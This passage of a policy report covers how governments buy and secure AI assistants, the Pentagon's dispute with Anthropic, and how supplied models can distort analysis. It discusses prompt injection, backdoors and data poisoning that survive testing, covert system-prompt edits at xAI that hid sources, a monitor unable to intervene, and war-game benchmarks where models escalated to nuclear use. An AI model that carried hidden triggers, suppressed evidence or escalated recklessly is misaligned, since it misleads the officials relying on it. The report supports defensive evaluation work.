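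None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations call for officials to consider reporting rules but do not create any. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. It has not released the full review, and the federal police say they have received no formal report of a crime and have not opened an investigation.

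### The European Union's exemption for defence

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor operates it. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act treats international law as a better framework for military AI. A German or Polish basing study would therefore follow national rules. If a ministry later used the same assistant for civilian work, the Act could apply to that use.

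The Act's main cybersecurity duty, in Article 15, covers "high-risk" systems such as those that sort job applicants or decide who receives benefits. Developers must protect these systems against outsiders who try to change the systems' behaviour. Where appropriate, that includes measures against data poisoning, tampered components, attacks on confidentiality, and inputs designed to make a model err. The last of these probably covers prompt injection. For most high-risk systems, developers check their own compliance.

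An assistant that summarises policy papers for a civilian ministry may not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, because the Act's list concerns decisions about people and a few critical services. A different article would still help to protect it by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to secure both the model and the computers that hold it. This requirement applies to models sold in Europe even if a defence ministry also buys them.

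Duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### NATO's Maven and its isolated cloud

NATO buys AI for its own headquarters as well as coordinating its members. In April 2025 it announced that it had bought a version of the Pentagon's Maven software from Palantir for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. The software brings together battlefield information and uses language models, among other tools, to help staff analyse it. NATO said the purchase was one of the fastest in its history, taking six months from stating the requirement to acquiring the system. It did not publish the security evidence it relied on.

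NATO still requires a security accreditation authority to approve systems that handle its classified information, the kind of decision that Britain abandoned. Each member remains responsible for its own national systems, so a British officer might use one AI tool that NATO had accredited and another whose risk a British project owner had accepted.

NATO also adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including reliability and traceability, but they are too general to test an assistant against. According to the Ministry of Defence, a NATO review board was developing a certification standard in 2024 for responsible AI, which could give members some shared evidence.

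In November 2025 NATO's technology agency signed a contract with Google Cloud for an "air-gapped" service, meaning one with no connection to the internet or to Google's ordinary cloud. It serves a joint NATO-Ukrainian centre in Poland that studies lessons from the war in Ukraine. An air gap blocks theft over the internet, but it doesn't block malicious text planted in material the AI system reads. Staff also have to bring in web pages and model updates by hand.

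### China's guidelines for government models

In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, issued guidelines on large models in government work. Under the guidelines, models may only assist officials, and departments must guard against false answers. Staff must keep state secrets and other sensitive information out of models that are not approved for classified material. The agencies also warned that data could leak when a system combines it, an aggregation problem that also concerns American officials.

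China puts more emphasis than the Western systems on sharing deployments. Under its guidelines, counties and lower levels of government should generally reuse models that a higher level has set up. This leaves fewer separate systems to protect, but a flaw in a provincial system could affect many offices at once. China publishes little that would let an outsider check how strictly departments follow the guidelines.

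### When the supplier answers to another state

A US ally that buys an American model depends on a company that must obey American law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 allows US authorities with a valid legal order to demand data that an American company controls, even if it is stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never go to the US government without France's consent. He added that this had never happened to the customers in question.

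A company can challenge such an order, and allies already share a great deal of intelligence with Washington, but allies also compete. If Britain and the United States both wanted the airfield at Site B, American negotiators would benefit from knowing the most the British team would pay.

The US government can also affect whether a service stays available. In March 2025, while pressing Ukraine over peace talks, it suspended the country's access to commercial satellite images bought through a US government programme. After the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, he lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped providing services to the court itself.

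An ally that tries to regulate its suppliers may also face pressure from Washington. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) describes the Trump administration's anger at Australian laws on social media and payments for news, and predicts that the Medicare breach will add to the strain. Australia also needs the AI companies' cooperation. While preparing to penalise them, it is encouraging them to train models there, partly to gain "access and influence".

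Hosting the model domestically is the simplest remedy. It puts the machines under local physical protection and makes local inspection easier, but the CLOUD Act's reach depends on who controls the data, not where it is stored. A US court could still order an American company to hand over data from a data centre it runs in Sydney.

An isolated cloud gives better protection if the customer's own staff operate it, because the vendor cannot hand over files that it cannot reach. Britain's defence ministry has bought one from Google, and Australia is paying Amazon Web Services to build one for top-secret work. The vendor cannot switch off an isolated system remotely, but it can stop sending fixes and new models, so a long dispute would leave the customer with an ageing system.

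A domestic model removes more of the dependence. France's armed forces ministry has an agreement to use models from Mistral, a French company, on French infrastructure. Few countries have a company like that, and a Danish ministry using Mistral would still depend on a foreign supplier, though one subject to EU law. Most domestic models would also still run on American-designed chips. A domestic vendor's model might be easier to hijack than an American one, so a ministry would have to test it just as thoroughly.

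Open-weight models protect best against being cut off, because nobody can take back weights that a ministry has already copied. The ministry can also inspect them for backdoors. But it has to provide the computers, filters and security staff. Many of the most capable open models are also Chinese, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which did badly against the swarm of AI attackers. An ally might reasonably accept a less capable open model on an isolated machine for the price note, and use an American service for published material.

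### Who decides, and on what evidence

| System | Who accepts the risk | Main evidence | Rules specific to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department | An authorizing official | An assessment of the system's security controls | A guide that is mostly optional, with stricter rules due under the 2026 defence act |
| UK Ministry of Defence | The project's Senior Responsible Owner | A risk register and tests, sometimes with an independent review | JSP 936, which is compulsory, and a voluntary security code |
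| Australian government | An authorising officer in each agency | An independent IRAP report, for cloud services | A policy for civilian agencies that excludes defence and intelligence |
| European Union | Member states, for defence; developers check most high-risk civilian systems | National rules for defence; the developer's own assessment for most high-risk systems | The AI Act, which excludes defence and delays its high-risk duties until at least December 2027 |
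| NATO | A security accreditation authority | An accreditation file, normally unpublished | General principles for responsible use |
| China | The department or higher-level body that deploys the model | Little public information | The October 2025 guidelines |

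## What happens when a government depends on one vendor?

Until 2026 the Pentagon depended on one company's model, Anthropic's Claude, for AI on its classified networks. After a contract dispute, the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars or limits a supplier on national security grounds, but took more than seven months to stop using Claude. Two federal courts have since ruled on the dispute, and the evidence before them is unusually specific about how much control a vendor keeps over a model after a government installs it.

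### How Claude reached classified networks

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department started using Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers, on platforms run by the company's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude also became part of Palantir's Maven software, which analysts use to look through satellite images and drone footage. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish summary of BBC reporting, Claude and other language models then helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.

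Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the department asked for the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do. The department held that no company should decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every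 AI contract.

Two episodes added to the department's worries. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to either limit. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation while talking to a defence software company. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports that Anthropic filed identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. Even so, an officer planning an operation would reasonably not want to wonder whether a supplier might object.

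On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's term. He threatened otherwise to designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Claude as too dangerous to use and the second treated it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments such as Defense six months to do so. An hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported the ban on all commercial dealings.

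### Two laws and two rulings

The department issued its formal designations on 3 March under two laws. According to Lawfare, a legal website, there was only one known earlier public use of either law.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add unwanted functions maliciously, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, add unwanted functions maliciously, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
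| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the first law concerns covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly and negotiated over them. Lin also found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment. To justify the designation, the department relied solely on a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Hegseth's announcement, while still negotiating with Anthropic. Michael called the company "hostile" in the memorandum, but two days later he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Lin took this as further evidence that the security rationale was a pretext.

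Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, read the second law more broadly, as concerned with what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever its motive. Katsas said he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report on myMotherLode. But Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the majority counted that as manipulation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas concluded the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

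Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, she read "otherwise manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

The two rulings' interpretations of the statutes can both stand because the statutes are worded differently. But the rulings conflict over why the department acted. Lin found that it retaliated for speech, while the D.C. majority found that it acted over a contract term it considered essential. The two courts also disagree about whether the department should have heard Anthropic's side first.

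The government's best argument is about uncertainty. At the May hearing its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the department feared future red lines that it would not know about, Law & Crime reported. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may decline the government's business, but likewise argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Commanders can't plan around a tool that might refuse an order for reasons they didn't know in advance.

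Anthropic accepts that the department can switch suppliers, but in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) it objected to the use of a law against sabotage when ordinary purchasing rules would have allowed the switch. This is the better argument on the narrow question of the label. The department had good reason not to build a weapon around Claude on Anthropic's terms, but it could have bought a different model. The D.C. majority answered that ending the contracts for the same stated reasons would have damaged Anthropic's reputation just as much, and that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to a slow review of each system.

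The ruling may affect many companies besides Anthropic. Lawyers writing in National Law Review think the government could now designate a company merely because it can cut off a customer for non-payment or send a software update. Almost every AI vendor can do at least one of these. A designation is therefore poor evidence that a product is insecure. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

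Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. For now the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

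### What the vendor can still do to an installed model

Michael claimed in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence before Lin contradicted this. Anthropic's own staff, who had an interest in saying so, said that once the company hands over the model to the department or its main contractor, it cannot change the model, shut it down or read the prompts. They also said the weights stay the same until someone installs a complete replacement, which the department and the cloud company test first. The government offered no evidence against this account and told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

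Government lawyers fell back on arguing that Anthropic might build hidden limits into a future version before delivery. Anthropic's lawyers called this a retreat, according to Law & Crime, but it is the more serious worry. Experiments with backdoors have shown that hidden behaviour can survive ordinary testing. The department tests each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work, and Lin noted that the government had not explained why those tests would miss such limits. The research on backdoors would have explained this better than anything in the government's filings, though it would also have applied to OpenAI and Google.

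The table shows what isolation does when the department or a contractor runs the model on a network with no connection to the vendor.

| What the vendor might do | Does isolation block it? | What else the department can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shape the model through training | No, because training comes before delivery | Test it, though a rare trigger may escape |
| Train it to refuse certain tasks | No | Try the real tasks before buying |
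| Change the filters around the model | Yes, if the department runs the filters | Demand notice and a test where the vendor runs them |
| Send an update | It blocks a remote update, but not a flaw in a version that staff bring in | Keep the old version until the new one passes |
| Act through support staff | Only if they work outside the network | Have a qualified person supervise them |
| End the licence | No, because the right to use the model is a legal matter | Negotiate a transition period |
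| Shut the model off | It blocks a remote command, but not an expiry date written into the software | Run a copy with the clock set forward |

Built-in refusals have already caused trouble. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to arrange suitable access. If the basing assistant refused to summarise a survey of ammunition storage at Site B, the analyst would at least know and could read the survey instead, but a weapons officer faced with a refusal might have no time to find an alternative.

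The refusals also help reconcile the courts' accounts of Anthropic's power. Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on Claude Gov. The D.C. majority stressed that Anthropic could train its restrictions into Claude. Both can be right, because Anthropic decides how to train the next model even if it has no access to the one already installed.

Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not intervene and Anthropic could not see the scores. One of Claude's replacements may give its vendor more control. OpenAI says that under its agreement for classified work, it can update the filters around its models itself. If that description is complete, OpenAI could change what an analyst receives on a classified system without delivering a new model, which Anthropic could not do. The department may be comfortable with this because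 OpenAI accepted its terms, but a later dispute would expose the department to the interference that Michael feared from Anthropic.

### How long it took to leave

Agencies that used Claude as a separate chat tool dropped it quickly. The Treasury removed it within a week. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". This suggests the department had no ready list of either.

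Claude was much harder to remove from classified work. Hegseth's six-month period ended in late August. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved to other models, that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would move by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The 90% was a spoken estimate, and it is unclear whether it referred to systems, users or tasks. The remaining work may well have been the most difficult to move, since people tend to move the easy things first.

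On 5 October the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 39 days after the deadline. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* carries the BBC report that prompted the announcement. Several people told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the previous week for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. They also said Claude was still embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim.

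Neither account is disinterested. Michael had negotiated with Anthropic and written the case for its designation, so an easy migration would vindicate him. Many of the BBC's sources, who included defence contractors, were anonymous, so outsiders cannot judge their motives. Perhaps Palantir had moved Maven's main functions off Claude early and left it in some others. The missed deadline is better evidence than either account, because the department set the date and confirmed when use ended.

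Some of the delay may have had nothing to do with software. The United States went to war with Iran the day after Hegseth set the deadline, and commanders would have been reluctant to change tools mid-campaign. A California injunction also suspended one designation from late March, although it left the department free to switch suppliers. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move, so the case does not show what happens when a vendor obstructs a customer's departure. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the BBC that the time the move took showed such systems are "not just plug and play".

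There is little good evidence about what users gained or lost. Michael said that people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster", but he gave no test results. A former senior defence official told the BBC that there had been concern about moving to OpenAI and other tools. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude account at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. That official blamed GenAI.mil's missing features, including a connection to email, rather than the change of model. A gap that large is still a security problem, because sooner or later someone will take official files home to work on them there.

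Contractors had to work out what the ban covered. It applies to products used "as part of the performance of" a defence contract, and National Law Review asks whether that includes a human resources tool that runs on Claude. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that, under the designation since struck down in California, government lawyers would have let contractors use Claude as a general tool to write software for defence systems. Firms could not assume that this assurance also applied to the other designation. Some may remove Claude everywhere, but they may not know all the places they use it. The basing team's consultants, for example, might not know which company's model their note-taking software uses.

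### Dependence without a quarrel

A vendor can disrupt a customer's work just by upgrading its products. When it retires a model on its own cloud, the basing team has to rewrite prompts and repeat its tests, and may get a different ranking of the three sites from the same documents. An isolated copy would keep working after the vendor retired the model, but its information about the three countries would become outdated, and attackers would have longer to study it. The department therefore needs to plan for the model's replacement even if it is happy with the supplier.

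Low introductory prices encourage agencies to build up this kind of dependence before they know what it will cost. In August 2025 GSA announced deals with OpenAI and Anthropic for $1 per agency. Nina-Simone Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, warned that the government could come to rely on both companies. Suppose the basing team pays $1 in the first year and $300,000 in each later year, while a rival charges $200,000. Moving the prompts, permissions and tests would cost $250,000. Leaving pays off only if

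(300,000 − 200,000) × years of use > 250,000

so the team would need to use the new product for more than two and a half years. The vendor can charge more than its rival as long as the difference stays below the cost of leaving. In Anthropic's case the price turned out not to be the problem. GSA suspended the company's models on its shared platform about six months after the deal, because of a dispute at another department.

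A government that depends on one vendor can also lose its own skills, and that loss is harder to price. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, points out that Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the Army, which gives the military less reason to learn to do the analysis itself. Toh also describes an Army memorandum that called a battlefield communications system built by Anduril, Palantir and others a "black box" because the Army could not control who had access to what. The Army says it has since reduced those problems. If nobody on the basing team can read an engineering survey without the assistant, the team cannot tell whether a replacement assistant is any good.

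When many parts of government use the same vendor, they are also all exposed to its flaws. Edwards warned that a single breach at OpenAI or Anthropic could expose data from many parts of government. A weakness like EchoLeak in one of GenAI.mil's models could affect a very large number of people before anyone noticed. But a single supplier can repair a flaw for everyone at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, while a hundred small suppliers would probably take much longer.

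### What each remedy adds to the work

Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading model changes so often. The department's agreements of May 2026 with other AI companies are its main answer. Having several vendors protects against an outage or a quarrel, but it can increase the risk of a leak. Suppose each of three vendors has a 1% chance of being unavailable on a given day and a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year, all independently. Then:

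chance that all three are unavailable = 0.01³ = 0.0001%

chance of at least one breach = 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

If all three vendors hold the basing files, the team has almost no risk of being left without an assistant, but nearly three times the risk of a leak. It could get most of the benefit by approving a second vendor but sending it no sensitive files until the first one fails. Someone would still have to pay for both models and test them after every update.

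The vendors are also less independent of one another than they appear. Anthropic told the court in April 2026 that Google and Amazon Web Services each owned at least 10% of its stock. The department could replace Claude with three models inside Maven and still depend completely on Palantir. Some US allies use Maven to share intelligence with Washington, so they depend on Palantir too. Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes, which would make a second model less useful as a check than it seems.

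Open weights protect a department from being cut off by its vendor and let its engineers retrain the model if it refuses a legitimate task. But anyone inside the department with permission to retrain the model could insert a backdoor. The department would have to assign different people to change the weights and to approve the changes, and repeat its security tests after each change. It would also have to employ people who understand the model, which is expensive but would help with the loss of skill.

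When a government hosts a model itself, the vendor can't shut it off remotely or see the prompts, even if a company owns the model. The department then has to repair the servers, watch the logs and vet the administrators, and a badly run government data centre could be less secure than a well-run commercial one. Hosting the model also doesn't make it easy to leave the vendor. Anthropic had no remote access to Claude on the department's systems, yet the department still missed its deadline.

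A tested exit plan addresses that delay most directly. The contract can require the vendor to export the data. Congress has told intelligence agencies to draft model terms that make systems easier to connect but, according to Toh, has not required agencies to use them. The basing team would also need to keep its own copies of the system prompt, the file permissions and a set of test questions with known answers. Once a quarter, it could switch off the main assistant for a day, load the backup and see what breaks. Each rehearsal creates another copy of sensitive material and another set of accounts, so the team has to delete the copy and close the accounts afterwards, or protect them as carefully as the originals. That is a lot of work for 30 analysts, so a department might sensibly run one backup service for many such teams. The rehearsal should also include a day with no assistant, because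 a flaw in shared software could disable both models at once.

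## Can a supplied model distort policy analysis?

A fully authorised assistant that nobody has attacked can still lead the basing team to the wrong site. Suppose the engineering survey of Site B estimates that runway repairs will take six months once the host government approves the funding, but the assistant's summary gives the repair time as six months without mentioning the funding. The survey is genuine, the analyst was allowed to read it, and no data left the system, so every security control has worked. The minister nevertheless tells the air force to expect a usable runway by the summer, although the funding may be years away.

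A tester who checked only for tampering would find nothing wrong with the summary. For policy analysis, integrity also has to include the soundness of the analysis, because the minister makes the same mistake whether a spy shortened the repair time or the model left out a condition.

### Leanings on foreign policy

A model can also lean towards some policies over others. Researchers first looked for such leanings with war games. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the best-known early study, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024. Each of five models played all eight countries in an invented world for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and the researchers found no pattern that would predict when. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained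 on human ratings, escalated most. All five models are now several generations old.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested models with single questions instead of a game. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Experts on the team wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void and must either accept the existing border or send troops into the disputed area. The researchers put different countries into each role to produce 66,473 questions, which they gave to seven models.

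When the only options were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. Llama 3.1 8B also chose force much more often than its larger version, so a vendor could change the advice by switching to a smaller version to save money. Differences between models were statistically significant only for escalation.

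The same two organisations then tested eight newer models on nuclear policy. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. The models often contradicted themselves:

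| Model | Escalation prompts where all five answers agreed | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

An analyst who asks once and pastes the answer into a memo may therefore be reporting a nearly random result. Consistent answers are not necessarily restrained either, since Gemini's were the most consistent but also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of cases.

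The models' leanings are not consistent across subjects. In the first benchmark, models recommended force most readily to the United States and Britain. In the second, they chose nuclear options least often for the United States, in about 10% of answers, and most often for North Korea, in 31%. Some of these differences may reflect sound analysis. Of the answers for China that the team examined closely, a quarter mentioned the country's policy of never using nuclear weapons first, as a good adviser would.

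In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games, in which they could learn about their opponents. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides threatened nuclear action in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, from a minor gesture to surrender.

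GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Still, policy teams usually work to a deadline and often mention it in the prompt.

### From simulated choices to real advice

The basing team will ask the assistant for summaries, comparisons and perhaps a ranking, not to play a president in a nuclear crisis. A model that picks a forceful option from a list may still summarise a lease accurately. Jensen and colleagues state that their multiple-choice format does not approximate real use. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of the nuclear questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A real adviser would often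 propose the same, but the original format did not allow that answer.

The benchmarks also lack a human comparison, so they cannot show whether the models are more hawkish than the officials they would advise. A 2024 exercise set in a crisis between the United States and China found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts, as Payne notes, but those models are old too. Together, the studies are good evidence that the choice of model and the wording of the question can change a recommendation, but weak evidence about which way a particular memo will lean.

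Elbaum and Panter think the alarm is premature because users can control escalation easily. They reran part of Rivera's game with a small open model, Mistral-7B. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76.

This is a useful result from one small model, but it counts every reduction in escalation as an improvement, and the less forceful course is not always wiser. The added instruction was under 50 words in a prompt of about 1,800, so anyone who can add a sentence or two to the system prompt may be able to change the recommendation substantially.

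The basing team can measure the model's leanings on the basing question. It could replace the names of the three host countries with neutral labels, shuffle their order and run the comparison 20 times, then do the same with the real names. If Site C usually ranks first when its host country has a neutral label and last when the country is named, the name is affecting the ranking. An analyst then has to find out why, because the model may be drawing on something relevant, such as a recent coup, or on a stereotype.

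### Instructions the analyst never sees

The vendor can change the system prompt without telling anyone, sometimes without its own managers knowing. Several incidents in 2025 at xAI, the developer of Grok, show how this happens.

In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. Users could find the instruction only because xAI let them read the prompt.

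On 14 May someone changed the prompt again, this time to make Grok give a particular response on a political subject. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok answered and then went on at length about attacks on white farmers in South Africa. xAI had a review process for prompt changes by then, but whoever made this one bypassed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

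The July incident seems to have been an accident. xAI explained that a software update brought back instructions the company had stopped using, and that these affected Grok's replies for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler' on a bad update*, 2025).

Grok 4 had a subtler fault that arose without a bad instruction. When users asked what it thought about a topic, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to align its answer with the company. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's account of this and the line xAI added to the prompt, which requires answers to come from independent analysis. An ordinary question such as "which site do you think is best?" could trigger the same kind of search.

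All these incidents involved the public Grok, not the government version that the Defense Department added to GenAI.mil in 2026. The May and July failures were too crude to stay hidden. The February instruction should worry an analyst more, because it removed evidence instead of adding opinions. If a similar instruction made the basing assistant skip sources critical of one host government, the memo would still be fluent and well cited, and its readers would have no reason to suspect anything was missing.

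A neutrality term in the contract would forbid a deliberate instruction of this kind but would not help the team detect one. The team is more likely to detect one if its regular test questions include some whose true answers would embarrass the vendor, the vendor's owner or one of the host governments.

### Propaganda written for models

A foreign government can try to influence every model at once by filling the web with text for them to take in. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites only republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. One of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day when The Decoder reported on it, which suggests that people are not the main audience. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies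 disinformation, call the tactic "LLM grooming" and make their case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

Studies have produced different results on how well it works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and they repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers. A later study in a Harvard Kennedy School journal, run from Manchester and Bern, put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories to four chatbots. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites.

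Both tests were small, and the choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between their results. NewsGuard began with stories it knew the network had pushed. It also sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it benefits from concern about the problem. But its result is plausible for obscure subjects. Lawfare describes "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a repeated falsehood dominates what a chatbot finds.

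The text may be getting into training data as well as search results. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training, and reported signs that models had absorbed some of them. That does not show that the pages changed many answers. The 250 documents that were enough to create a backdoor taught the model to react to a trigger and had no other text to compete with, whereas a false story about the war in Ukraine has to compete with a vast amount of accurate reporting.

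Little has been written about the airfield at Site B, so few sources would contradict a false story about it. A few dozen articles claiming that local people welcome the base, or that the ground floods every winter, are therefore a greater risk to the basing team than propaganda about famous disputes. For claims like these, the team should count the independent sources the assistant found, treating pages that copy one another as one source.

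### Sources that do not exist

Some official documents have cited evidence that does not exist. In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a review it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000. The review examined the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss appointments or other obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited nonexistent academic works. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

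In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte did not say that the model had caused the errors. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. That offers limited reassurance, because recommendations that stand without those sources may not have relied on them in the first place.

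A flagship White House report on children's health had a similar problem. In May 2025, the news site NOTUS found that it cited at least seven studies that did not exist. The administration blamed formatting problems.

A language model invents references easily because they follow a regular pattern. It can predict a likely author, title and journal separately, without checking that the combination exists. Retrieval helps by letting the assistant link each claim to a real file, but that file may not support the claim. The summary of the Site B runway could cite the correct page of the survey and still omit the condition about funding. Software can confirm that a source exists, but a person usually has to read the passage to check that it supports the memo.

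The basing team also has to ask its consultants how they used AI. GSA's contract clause doesn't normally cover a contractor's internal chatbot, so a polished report from a reputable firm could contain an invented engineering reference.

### Analysts who trust too much or too little

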